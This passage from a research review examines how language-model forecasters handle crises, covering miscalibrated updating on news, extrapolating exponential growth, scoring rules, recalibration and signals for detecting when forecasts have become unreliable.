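*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found the opposite fault. Its test, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. A model forecasts the event before and after it sees the news, and the researchers compare the change with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period. They use the crowd rather than the final outcome because a sensible update can move away from what eventually happens. For example, if a prime minister's main rival gives up, the forecast chance that the prime minister will leave office should fall, even if the prime minister then resigns for health reasons.

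The models usually changed their forecasts too little, and they were poor at choosing the direction. The best model agreed with the crowd on whether to raise, lower or keep a forecast only 35% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from random guessing. When the researchers asked only which way the news pointed, without asking for probabilities, the best agreement rate rose to 49%. The models seem to have been better at judging the direction of the news than at turning it into a probability.

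Some of this underreaction may come from the test. Models had to state their main forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a move from 60% to 65%. The researchers also had to guess which article had moved the crowd's forecast, by looking for news that resembled a forecaster's comment. If they picked an irrelevant article, a model that rightly ignored it would appear to underreact. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading systems have.

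Prophet Arena offers some evidence that larger models are cautious. Among markets that resolved "yes", most models gave lower probabilities than the market did, even though they had seen the market price. Llama 4 Scout rarely went near 100% even when traders were almost certain. But any less-informed forecaster looks too cautious if we count only events that happened. Across all events, stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 0.042 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for the market, so GPT-5's caution may have been justified.

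### How both can be true

A model can overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence if it treats every report as about equally informative.

Suppose a prime minister has a 20% chance of leaving, or odds of 1 to 4. An anonymous rumour should multiply those odds by 1.2, while a letter of no confidence from half the cabinet should multiply them by 16. A model that multiplies the odds by 3 after any relevant report would overreact to the rumour and underreact to the letter.

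| New report | Right forecast | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous rumour | 23% | 43% |
| Letter from half the cabinet | 80% | 43% |

The model is 20 points too high after the rumour and 37 points too low after the letter. Researchers would therefore conclude that it overreacts or underreacts to news depending on whether they tested it on rumours or major announcements.

Repetition creates the same combination. Suppose a second model gives the rumour its correct weight but counts ten outlets that copied it from one source as ten independent reports. It multiplies the odds by 1.2 ten times instead of once and ends up at 61% rather than 23%.

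EvolveCast contains some evidence that language models forecast worse when the news moves fast. When Yuan and colleagues supplied the whole sequence of news items instead of only the latest, the two larger models agreed with the crowd less often. In the version that asked only for a direction, one of them wrongly answered "up" 278 times when the crowd hadn't moved, compared with 221 times when it saw a single item. So the models moved too little after one report but gave more false alarms after several. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), another test of small models, found that the average forecast rose from 20% with no retrieved articles to 46% with three to five, and that fabricated news could also move forecasts.

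If larger models share this weakness, in a crisis they would overreact to more rumours and copied reports, and underreact to more decisive events, such as resignations and ceasefires. Moving every forecast towards the base rate would reduce the errors from rumours but increase the errors after decisive events. It would be better to remove copied reports and ask how much more likely each remaining report would be if the event were coming than if it were not.

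### A comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to compare the same LLM forecaster on event questions in a crisis and in a calm period. The war study covers only a crisis, while TimeSeek and the studies of added news don't separate busy days from quiet ones. The nearest comparison, *When Valid Signals Fail* (2026), concerns numerical series and measures trading returns, which are a poor substitute for calibration on coups and resignations. It found that a trading program that used a language model's reading of the news did worse than one that didn't when markets were volatile, but that the gap narrowed or reversed in calm markets.

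These studies also used models that are behind the current ones. EvolveCast used small models from 2024 and early 2025, the added-news study used larger ones from 2025, and TimeSeek and the war study used models from late 2025 and early 2026. Since summer 2025, the best bots have gone from well behind Metaculus's Pro Forecasters to roughly level with them. The studies mostly tested single models with simple prompts, whereas the best systems combine several models and check their reasoning. Newer systems may handle rumours much better, but their higher average scores on ordinary questions don't show that they do.

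Metaculus could test this with its existing questions by measuring the news flux just before each forecast. If the bots are less well calibrated on the busiest tenth of questions than on the rest, they probably do get worse when news moves fast. The Pros' forecasts on the same questions would help to show why. If the Pros' scores fall just as much, the questions were probably harder for everyone, but if only the bots' scores fall, the problem is more likely to be with the bots. The spring 2026 season had 297 questions, so its busiest tenth would contain only about 30, and a clear answer would require several seasons of data.

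## How language models forecast epidemics, prices and other series that may reverse

Many forecasting questions in a crisis are about a number, such as how many people will catch a disease or how high prices will go. The answer often depends on when fast growth will stop. Two papers from the Forecasting Research Institute tested language models on such questions, and their results seem to conflict. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts because they extended growth too far in the upper ends of their ranges. Six months later, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that the upper ends were usually too low and that more capable models did better.

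### When more capable models did worse

Merrill and colleagues gave about 30 models the recent history of a series and asked for five percentiles of a later value. The outcome should fall below the 90th percentile, for example, 90% of the time. They scored the answers with the CRPS, which grades the whole distribution, and compared each model's average score with its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many general benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

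The cleanest test used 50 simulated epidemics. Cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The models received the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The measure always came after day 60, so those numbers contained no sign of it. As a control, the researchers used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in a similar way.

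The table shows the rank correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy. It would be +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

| Series | How far ahead | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | 30–210 days | −0.62 (−0.83 to −0.26) |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | 30–210 days | +0.61 (+0.30 to +0.82) |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 (−0.78 to −0.19) |
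| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 (−0.82 to −0.40) |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 (−0.82 to −0.25) |
| Measles, 1,339 seasons in US states | 2 weeks | +0.64 (+0.33 to +0.85) |
| Measles, the same seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 (−0.69 to −0.03) |

More capable models did worse when growth accelerated and then slowed or reversed. In a hyperinflation, a slower rise in prices is enough to cause this. On straight-line series, more capable models did better even when the series dropped permanently (+0.70). Influenza, which rose less steeply than the worst measles outbreaks, showed no clear relationship between capability and performance.

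Merrill and colleagues also found the pattern in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete for land and wealth. The correlation fell from +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to −0.42 at 210 turns. It was negative for the four quantities that often decline, such as a civilization's treasury, and positive for its overall score and its technologies, which it can't lose.

These correlations reflect how the models rank, not how much they differ. Some are also fragile. Without the three Mistral models, the measles correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be chance. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends had broken, so those results can't be used to estimate how often models would fail this way in practice.

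A comparison within one family of models gives stronger evidence that capability itself is involved. The researchers tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The models continued 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series. This table gives the median CRPS at 210 days; lower scores are better.

| Model | Epidemics | Straight lines |
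|---|---|---|
| Smaller, before post-training | 190 | 5.3 |
| Smaller, after | 230 | 6.4 |
| Larger, before | 680 | 5.4 |
| Larger, after | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was much worse than either alone. The averages are more extreme than the medians because some forecasts were impossibly large. The simulated populations had at most a million people, but the larger post-trained model's average error was in the quadrillions, even after the researchers removed the highest and lowest tenths of the results.

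### How the upper end can ruin a forecast

When a forecast consists of percentiles, the CRPS is roughly a sum of penalties, one for each percentile. If the 90th percentile is *u* and the outcome is *y*, its penalty is

0.1 × (*u* − *y*) if the outcome is below *u*, and 0.9 × (*y* − *u*) if it is above.

An outcome above the forecast's 90th percentile therefore incurs nine times the penalty of one the same distance below it. This usually discourages forecasters from setting that percentile too low. But when something is growing exponentially, a forecast can be so far too high that it still incurs a large penalty.

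Suppose a disease causes 1,000 cases this week and the weekly number keeps doubling. In ten weeks it would reach about a million. A cautious system puts its 90th percentile for that week at 20,000, while a system that follows the growth puts it at 1,000,000.

| Cases in the tenth week | Penalty for 20,000 | Penalty for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (growth breaks) | 1,800 | 99,800 |
| 200,000 (growth slows but continues) | 162,000 | 80,000 |

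If growth stops, the system that predicted it would continue receives a penalty 55 times as large. The lower end of a range can't be wrong by this much, because there can't be fewer than zero cases.

The models' errors fit this account. In the strategy game, for quantities that often decline, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. The correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. The more capable models gave wider ranges, rather than the narrower ones one might expect from an overconfident forecaster, and the extra width included a higher upper end.

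### Why a yes-or-no score misses it

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question can't be worse than 1, however far a forecast overshoots. Suppose one system gives equal chances to 100 and 1,000 cases, while another gives an 80% chance to 100 cases and a 20% chance to 100,000. If there turn out to be 100 cases, the second system scores better on whether cases will exceed 500 (0.04 against 0.25, where lower is better), even though its higher figure was 100 times the first system's.

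| Forecast | Brier score for "more than 500 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on 100, 50% on 1,000 | 0.25 | 225 |
| 80% on 100, 20% on 100,000 | 0.04 | 3,996 |

The second forecast looks much better on the yes-or-no question because it gave only a 20% chance to the wrong answer. But the CRPS adds a penalty for that 20% at every threshold up to 100,000.

Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in real forecasts. When they converted the strategy-game forecasts into answers to yes-or-no questions, the correlation with capability was +0.50. When they scored the same forecasts with the CRPS, it was −0.51. For measles at 16 weeks, they tried nine thresholds across the range where most outcomes fell. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine but worse CRPS. Since the CRPS adds up Brier scores across all thresholds, the extra penalty for more capable models must come mainly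 from thresholds higher than almost any outcome.

The right score for a forecast depends on the decision it informs. A hospital that will open a spare ward if cases pass 500 needs an accurate probability for that threshold, and it is unaffected if the system also overestimates the chance of 100,000 cases. A health ministry that orders vaccine in proportion to the forecast's 90th percentile would waste a great deal of money because of the same error. AI systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but those results come from yes-or-no questions, so they are little evidence of how well the systems would serve such a ministry.

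### Telling a model what it is forecasting

In most of these tests, the models received only numbers. In practice, an LLM forecaster would also be told whether the numbers described an epidemic or a currency, and might predict that the growth would end.

A general warning had little effect. When Merrill and colleagues added the words "the current trend may or may not continue", the correlation stayed at −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation, but weakened to −0.26 for house prices.

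The effect of naming the subject varied between series. When the prompt gave the country and starting date of each COVID-19 series, the correlation between model capability and performance rose from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models now did better. The correlation for house prices also became positive, rising by 0.86. It rose by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, but didn't change for hyperinflation.

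The improvements for COVID-19 and housing may not carry over to a new crisis. All these models were trained on text written after those events, so the more capable ones may have done better because they retained more about how the events ended. In a more useful test, the models were told that the measles series came from a communicable disease, but not which disease, state or year. This information moved the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08, which suggests that general knowledge about epidemics removed most of the disadvantage. It helped much less at 12 weeks.

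The hyperinflation results show that a model can have the right knowledge and fail to use it in a forecast. When asked directly what had been happening to the economy during each of the 12 episodes, four models correctly identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In one forecast based on Brazilian prices for 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", then continued "But following the trend" and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

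A model's explanation may mention a possible reversal even when its percentiles don't reflect one. Users who read only the explanation could think the forecast is more cautious than it is. An operator could check by asking the model for the probability that growth will reverse and comparing the answer with the percentiles. If the model gives a currency reform a 30% chance, its 25th percentile should be a plausible post-reform price level.

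### Upper ends that were too low

Forecasts are hard to judge because history happens only once. In November, Lee and colleagues got around this by using simulated worlds. They ran eight games of Freeciv to turn 60, saved them, and continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers, which produced a distribution of outcomes to compare forecasts against. The 24 models tested, including newer ones such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, read a report on the state of the game and gave percentiles for quantities such as the number of cities captured.

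Outcomes should exceed an accurate forecast of the 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time. In the game, they exceeded the forecast 58.9% of the time at 30 turns ahead and 55.8% at 150 turns. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of the 1,339 measles seasons, where outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 60.4% of the time at two weeks and 82.3% at 20 weeks. All 28 models in the measles comparison set the percentile too low.

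Forecasts were still too low when the prompt named the disease. On a smaller set of matched forecasts at 20 weeks, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 85.5% of the time when the prompt contained only numbers and 91.8% when it also identified the data. If the label made models lower their forecasts, that would explain both this result and the smaller disadvantage of capable models when the prompt named the subject, because fewer forecasts would be far too high and more would be too low.

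More capable models made better numerical forecasts in the strategy game, with a correlation of +0.59, and the correlation was positive at every horizon. They also did better in a city simulator (+0.82) and in simulated epidemics (+0.75). But even the best model in the strategy game had almost six times the excess error of a simple rule that assumed each quantity would change as it had in the other games. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they hadn't seen how the other games went.

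### How far the two papers fit together

The claims about upper ends conflict less than they seem to. Calibration depends on how often outcomes exceed a percentile, while the CRPS also depends on how large the misses are. In the example above, suppose there is a 30% chance that growth continues and leads to 200,000 cases, and that otherwise the trend breaks. Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 90th percentile 10% of the time.

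| 90th percentile | How often outcomes exceed it | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30% | 49,860 |
| 200,000 | Never | 13,860 |
| 1,000,000 | Never | 93,860 |

The count shows that the 20,000 figure is too low. Raising it to 1,000,000 brings the count closer to 10% but nearly doubles the penalty. Similarly, the capable models in Merrill and colleagues' study had better-calibrated upper percentiles for measles than weaker models did, but a worse average CRPS.

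Merrill and colleagues' own figures show that the upper ends of the models' forecast ranges were too low on average. At 16 weeks, only 21% of measles outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. Only 10% fell below the median forecast, so most seasons turned out worse than the models expected. That makes it hard to accept one part of their explanation, that capable models scored poorly because of routine seasons in which cases stayed near the median forecast and far below the raised upper end. A few forecasts that were far too high seem a likelier cause, since three models had average errors of more than 100,000 cases, while some of the best had about 400.

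The choice of series also matters. The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation tests all include a break in growth, which favours lower forecasts. The measles test favours higher forecasts, because they all begin before the season's peak and the researchers left out seasons that never reached 50 cases in a week, which removes outbreaks that died out early. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they needed the complete season to choose the starting points. Some of the 82.3% may therefore come from this selection, though probably not most of it, since 50 cases is a low threshold for a whole state.

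For simulated epidemics, the information in the prompt may explain much of the disagreement. Merrill and colleagues supplied numbers without context and asked for forecasts up to seven months ahead. In the November test, the prompt gave the region's population of 5,000 and the disease's rate of spread, and the forecasts covered only 20 or 40 days. The population figure rules out a forecast of a million infections. Even so, only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard epidemic equation that used only the numbers in the prompt.

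Scoring against 1,000 continuations removes luck from the scores but doesn't explain why the rankings differ. Lee and colleagues also subtract the error that even a perfect forecaster would make. That error is the same for every model on a given question, so subtracting it can't change which forecast scores better.

The two papers' conflicting results on the strategy game Freeciv are still unexplained. Both tests started from turn 60 and gave models a similar written report, but at 150 turns ahead, Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of −0.36 and Lee and colleagues found a positive one. The length of the forecast therefore doesn't explain the difference. The newer test put up to 20 questions in one prompt, but that doesn't explain it either, because asking them one at a time gave almost the same correlation (+0.61).

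More capable models might do better in the November version of the benchmark because fewer of its quantities reverse. Merrill and colleagues used an earlier version of the benchmark, which *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes. That version used 11 games, continued each one only once, and asked about treasuries, which fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases. In the November version, technologies and wonders (great buildings such as the Pyramids) account for 58% of the total error before the subtraction, and a civilization doesn't lose technologies. But the two papers also used different models and rescaled errors differently, and nobody has yet tested the newer models on the older questions.

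### Forecasting a market crash

The housing series comes closest to the kind of crash that worries investors. The models were given five years of prices up to December 2005, near the top of the American housing bubble, and forecast prices three years later. More capable models did worse, and the negative correlation between capability and performance was the strongest among the real-world series. But the 19 cities in the data all went through the same national crash, so they provide much less evidence than 19 separate crashes would.

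Calibration, which is meant to correct a model's forecasts, can itself damage forecasts of one-day price moves. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, a case study from August 2026, concerns forecasts of next-day market risk that calibration made degenerate. In the extreme case, a degenerate forecast stays the same whatever the news.

Recalibrating a model on a calm period can remove its warnings. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of a large fall in share prices on most days and 40% on days with alarming news. In a calm year, large falls follow 5% of days of each kind. An operator who recalibrates on that year will replace the 40% with 5%. The model will then be perfectly calibrated on that year's record, but it will never raise an alarm because it will forecast 5% every day.

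Suppose a crash then begins, and large falls follow half of the alarming days. On those days, the original 40% forecast would have had an expected Brier score of 0.26, while the recalibrated 5% forecast does worse, at 0.45. The operator was right that the alarms had been worthless in the calm year, but had no evidence about how they would perform in a crash. Measuring how much the forecasts still vary after recalibration would at least show that the system had stopped responding to news.

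In volatile markets, the trading program in *When Valid Signals Fail* did better without a language model's reading of the news, so a model's alarms may not be good guides to trading. Before trusting the alarms or using calibration to suppress them, an operator needs to test them on crashes that happened after the model's training data ended, and there have been few of those.

### Which end to widen

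An operator who knows that a system's ranges fail in crises might widen them by moving both ends away from the median. In a growing series, this can do more harm than good. Suppose the system that follows growth gives a 10th percentile of 5,000 cases, a median of 100,000 and a 90th percentile of 1,000,000. The operator doubles the distance from the median to each end, stopping at zero, so the range becomes 0 to 1,900,000. Growth then breaks, and there are 2,000 cases.

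| | Original range | Stretched range |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 5,000 | 0 |
| Upper end | 1,000,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Contains the outcome? | No | Yes |
| Penalty for the lower end | 2,700 | 200 |
| Penalty for the upper end | 99,800 | 189,800 |

The range now contains the outcome, so coverage improves, but the total penalty nearly doubles. Widening the range on a logarithmic scale, a natural choice for something that grows exponentially, would be even worse, because it would raise the upper end to 10 million.

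The same stretch does too little for a forecast that is too low. If the cautious system has a median of 3,000 cases and an upper end of 20,000, doubling the distance between them raises the upper end only to 37,000, which is still far too low if there are 200,000 cases.

The operator therefore needs to correct the top and bottom of the forecast range separately for each kind of quantity. In the November Freeciv test at 150 turns, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile too often for eight of the nine kinds of quantity, so most forecasts needed a higher top end. The exception was wonders, where outcomes exceeded it only 8.2% of the time. Lee and colleagues report that in the earlier version, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the 10th percentile at the longest horizons, so those forecasts needed a much lower bottom end.

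Past forecast errors are a poor guide to which way a series will move when it is about to reverse. While an epidemic is growing, outcomes keep exceeding the forecasts, so a rule that adjusts for those errors will keep raising the upper end of the forecast range, which will be highest just as cases peak.

Forecasting the break explicitly may work better. The system would estimate the chance that growth continues, forecast the number of cases in each scenario, and combine the two. With a 30% chance of 200,000 cases and a 70% chance of 2,000, the median is 2,000 and the 90th percentile is 200,000. Stretching either system's original range would not produce that forecast. The model would also have to give a probability of reversal instead of just mentioning the possibility. Neither paper tested this method, and its accuracy depends on the 30% estimate, which should come from counting how often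 similar outbreaks kept growing. A firm limit, such as the number of people who could catch the disease, is easier to apply and would have ruled out the wildest forecasts in both papers.

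## Can a system tell in time that its forecasts have become unreliable?

Before a system can widen its ranges, refuse to forecast or make its forecasts expire early, its operator has to notice the crisis while it is still going on. A run of bad results would be the surest sign, but results often arrive too late, so the operator has to use faster signals, such as the number of news reports, market prices or disagreement among forecasts. Most of these show that something has changed or that an event is hard to predict, but they don't show that the system's probabilities are wrong.

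### Bursts of news

For most political questions, the rate of news reports is the fastest signal. An operator can count reports every few minutes, using the system's own searches or a public database such as GDELT, which monitors news around the world. But reports arrive in clumps even on ordinary days, so an alarm that responded to every short gap between them would go off constantly.

Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, solves this by attaching a penalty to the start of each burst. In the simplest version, reports arrive either at a normal rate or at a higher one. At a rate of *r* reports a day, a gap of *x* days between two reports has a cost of

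*r* × *x* − ln *r*

The score is low when the rate fits the gap well. The method labels each gap "normal" or "burst" so that the sum of all scores and penalties is as low as possible.

Suppose searches on the prime minister usually turn up 6 reports a day, and the burst rate is set at 24 a day. With 180 gaps between reports, Kleinberg's usual penalty for switching to the burst state is ln 180, or about 5.2. A cabinet revolt then brings 90 reports a day, about 16 minutes apart, and each of these gaps favors the burst rate over the usual rate by 1.19 in log-likelihood. It takes five such gaps, or 80 minutes, for the total to exceed the penalty and set off the alarm, so two or three reports in quick succession would not be enough.

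That is fast enough for most purposes, but the method has the weaknesses of any news count, including false alarms from royal funerals and copied wire stories. On social media, advertising bots or a film star's fans can cause a burst of activity on their own. It helps to check whether several kinds of activity have risen together.

### Volatile prices and change points

Market volatility also rises in many crises, but how quickly the estimate rises depends on how the operator calculates it. In the earlier example of a share that normally moves by 1% a day and then falls by 5%, the GARCH estimate rose to 1.8%. Volatility measured over the past 60 trading days would rise only to about 1.2%, because 59 of those days were calm.

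Change-point detection tests whether the old pattern has ended. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) estimates the "run length", the time since the pattern last changed. With each new observation, the run either grows by one or drops back to zero. The operator supplies the chance of a change on any given day. The method then updates the probability of every possible run length according to how well the data in that run predict the new observation.

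A simplified example has only two regimes, a calm one with typical daily moves of 1% and a turbulent one with typical daily moves of 3%. If the chance of a change is 1 in 250 on any day, one 3% move raises the probability of turbulence from 0.4% to only 7%. A second in a row raises it to 58%, and a third to 96%. A single 5% move would raise it from 0.4% to 99%.

Adams and MacKay's forecast is an average over all possible run lengths, meaning the time since the last change. The forecast range widens automatically just after a probable change, because there are few observations from the new regime, and then narrows as data arrive. They tried the method on daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from mid-1972 to mid-1975, which included an oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. They plot the estimated run lengths alongside these events but don't measure detection delays or false alarms.

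The method also works on counts. Adams and MacKay applied it to weekly numbers of coal-mining disasters, and an operator could apply it to daily numbers of news reports. But it assumes that observations within a regime are independent, and news outlets often copy or follow up on one another's reports.

### When every detector goes off

Even a perfect detector of change might not show which forecasts have failed. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight models that filled in missing details of a company's sales orders, such as the payment terms. Each model gave a list of possible answers that was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020, set the length of the lists using orders from February to July, and tested the models on later orders.

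| What the model predicted | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Delivery terms, by item | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, by order | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

During the same pandemic, the eight models' coverage fell by anywhere from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. In a similar test on orders from 2018 and 2019, no model's coverage fell by more than two points.

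Adaptive conformal inference, which lengthens the lists after misses, restored 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage in the three worst cases, but the lists became very long. Those for the sales group contained 74–89% of the 459 possible answers, or at least 340 names. Lee considered only the shipping-conditions model still usable, as its lists contained about 30% of the 45 options.

Lee also ran three standard shift detectors, which compare new data with old without needing to know the outcomes. One trains a program to tell old orders from new ones, and the program succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. All three detectors signalled a change for all eight models, in one detector's case partly because Lee counted any score above 0.002 as a change, while the usual threshold is 0.1. The strength of the signal had almost no relationship to the loss of coverage (a correlation of at most 0.19),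 so a higher threshold would have produced fewer alarms but would not have singled out the models that lost the most coverage.

The detectors were right that the data had changed, since the later orders had new document numbers, products and customers. The effect on each model depended on how much it relied on those details. The models that failed worst got about half of their predictive power from a single input, such as the document number. This share was a much better warning sign than the detectors, with a correlation of 0.83, and Lee could calculate it before the test period. But it worked much less well for other kinds of model, including a small neural network, so it may not carry over to language models.

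The three worst models also became more confident as their coverage collapsed. An operator who watched for drops in confidence would have noticed some of the moderate failures but missed the severe ones.

These models sorted business records rather than forecasting events, but the study is still a good reason to test whether a crisis detector predicts a loss of calibration, not just whether it detects crises. For an LLM forecaster, the nearest equivalent of Lee's warning sign may be dependence on a single source. An operator could check for this by removing the most influential article and rerunning the forecast. If the prime minister's chance of leaving falls from 60% to 20% without one anonymous report, the forecast is fragile. The operator would still have to check whether fragile forecasts turn out worse.

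### Disagreement between forecasts

Many systems already run several times and combine the results, as *AIA Forecaster* describes, so measuring the spread between runs takes almost no extra work. Research cited in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) gives some reason to expect this spread to rise in a crisis, because it found that professional economists tend to disagree more and make larger errors after a shock.

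*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared possible signals of forecast error on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Models' stated confidence in their forecasts had no clear relationship with their accuracy, as measured by Brier scores. The spread between repeated runs was more informative, but it distinguished poorly between larger and smaller errors on the most uncertain questions, which are probably the ones that matter in a crisis.

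The best signal came from a separate small model that Dai and colleagues trained on past outcomes and on how much human forecasters disagreed. But this model receives only the question and the initial forecast, not the news, so if those two inputs are the same, its uncertainty estimate will be the same during a coup as on a quiet day.

A signal that predicts bad scores may be detecting hard questions rather than a faulty forecaster. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two. The study uses the archive of Ramdowar's own company, in which seven AI advisers, all based on Google's Gemini, forecast the price changes of 232 assets over one quarter. The next table sorts 928 forecasts by how much the advisers disagreed.

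| Disagreement | Advisers' average error | Error from predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Second | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Third | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 | 21.2 |

The last column shows that disagreement is a weaker warning sign than the average errors suggest. The advisers disagreed most about volatile assets, for which any forecast would have had large errors, and their forecasts for these assets were no worse relative to the simple alternative. Picking the quarter of assets with the lowest past volatility gave a lower average error, 8.0 points, than picking by disagreement, but this advantage disappeared when Ramdowar left out the first of the four periods.

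When runs diverge, an operator has reason to widen the forecast range for a price, but not necessarily to abstain. If the runs diverge because the vote is close, a forecast near 50% may be right.

Agreement between runs can be misleading too, because they can share an error. The average error of two forecasts is at least half the gap between them, but it can be much larger. If two runs give 60% and 70% and the correct probability is 20%, half the gap is 5 points, while the average error is 45. In tests where the correct probability was known, *Probability Contracts* (2026) found that this minimum was only 11–52% of the average error.

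Models from different companies can make similar errors, which limits the value of comparing their forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. This figure overstates how many faults they share, because Spiro measured each error against the final outcome, and by that measure even two forecasters who correctly give 50% to every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people, so agreement among these three models was probably weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

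Whether a system detects the problem also depends on how it measures the spread of its answers. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) gave models less and less of the information they needed to answer questions. The variety of their answers grew, as it should, but the share of runs giving the most common answer stayed high even as performance collapsed, so an operator who tracked only that share would have seen little wrong.

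A system can also forecast related questions and check that its answers are consistent. For example, the chance that a prime minister leaves within 30 days can't be lower than the chance of leaving within seven. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that forecasters that were more consistent on some of these checks also tended to have better Brier scores. That helps in choosing a forecaster, but it doesn't show that a given forecaster becomes less consistent on the days when its forecasts are bad.

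### Asking the model

The simplest check is to ask a model whether it can handle the question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had small models decide, before answering a maths or science question, whether to attempt it or pass it to a stronger system. Perfect decisions scored 1, while a model that made the same choice every time scored at most 0.5. Without training, four of the six models scored about 0.5 on maths. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised all six to between 0.75 and 0.89 without making them worse at maths. On science questions, the trained models scored only 0.57 to 0.69.

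This training would be hard to repeat for crises. Yang and colleagues determined which questions each model could solve by running it on each one five times and checking the answers. A forecast can't be checked this way, because the event happens only once and its outcome may not be known for weeks.

Another approach is to identify what could change the forecast. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. In the forecast about the prime minister, a crux might be whether the finance minister has joined the revolt. If a model could name its cruxes in advance, an operator would know which developments to watch.

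Reber and colleagues asked models to predict the cruxes for 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions, and compared these predictions with the points on which repeated forecasts actually differed. They pooled the two lists, grouped questions with the same meaning, and counted how many groups contained questions from both lists.

| | Groups containing both | Expected if items were shuffled between the lists |
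|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13% | 39% |
| Metaculus questions | 40% | 71% |

The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than expected by chance. In the Metaculus test, the model that predicted the cruxes hadn't seen the news that the forecasts used, which may explain part of the gap. But in the basketball test, it had read every scouting report the forecasts used. Most of the models were small, and the count gives trivial and important cruxes equal weight.

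*CruxBench* (2026) weights each crux by how far a market price moves when its answer becomes known. Reber and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.016 bits, roughly the information in a price move from 50% to 57%, compared with 0.007 bits for choosing moments at random.

Comparing finished forecasts to see where they differ is more reliable. In the basketball test, five runs revealed 61% of the cruxes that nine runs did. During a revolt, an operator could run the system nine times, find that the forecasts differ about the finance minister, and set the forecast to expire when the minister makes a statement.

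Testing what a model remembers about similar past events may also help. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* ran this test on the ten past events most similar to each question. A model's expected Brier score was about 0.06 worse if it had the outcomes of three of the ten events wrong, rather than only some of their details. The score was only about 0.02 worse if it couldn't recall three of the events at all. An operator can run this test before the forecast question's outcome is known, but the models in that study had no news search, and an unusual crisis may have few similar events to test.

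### How strongly to respond to an alarm

None of these signals is close to perfect, and crises are rare, so most alarms are likely to be false. Suppose 5% of days are crisis days, and a detector catches 80% of them but also goes off on 10% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, it catches 40 of the 50 crisis days and raises 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

Suppose that when the system gives an event a 90% chance, the event happens 60% of the time in a crisis and 90% of the time otherwise. The base rate is 50%. The table shows how different responses change the expected Brier score, where positive numbers are improvements.

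| Response to every alarm | Change on a real alarm | Change on a false alarm | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
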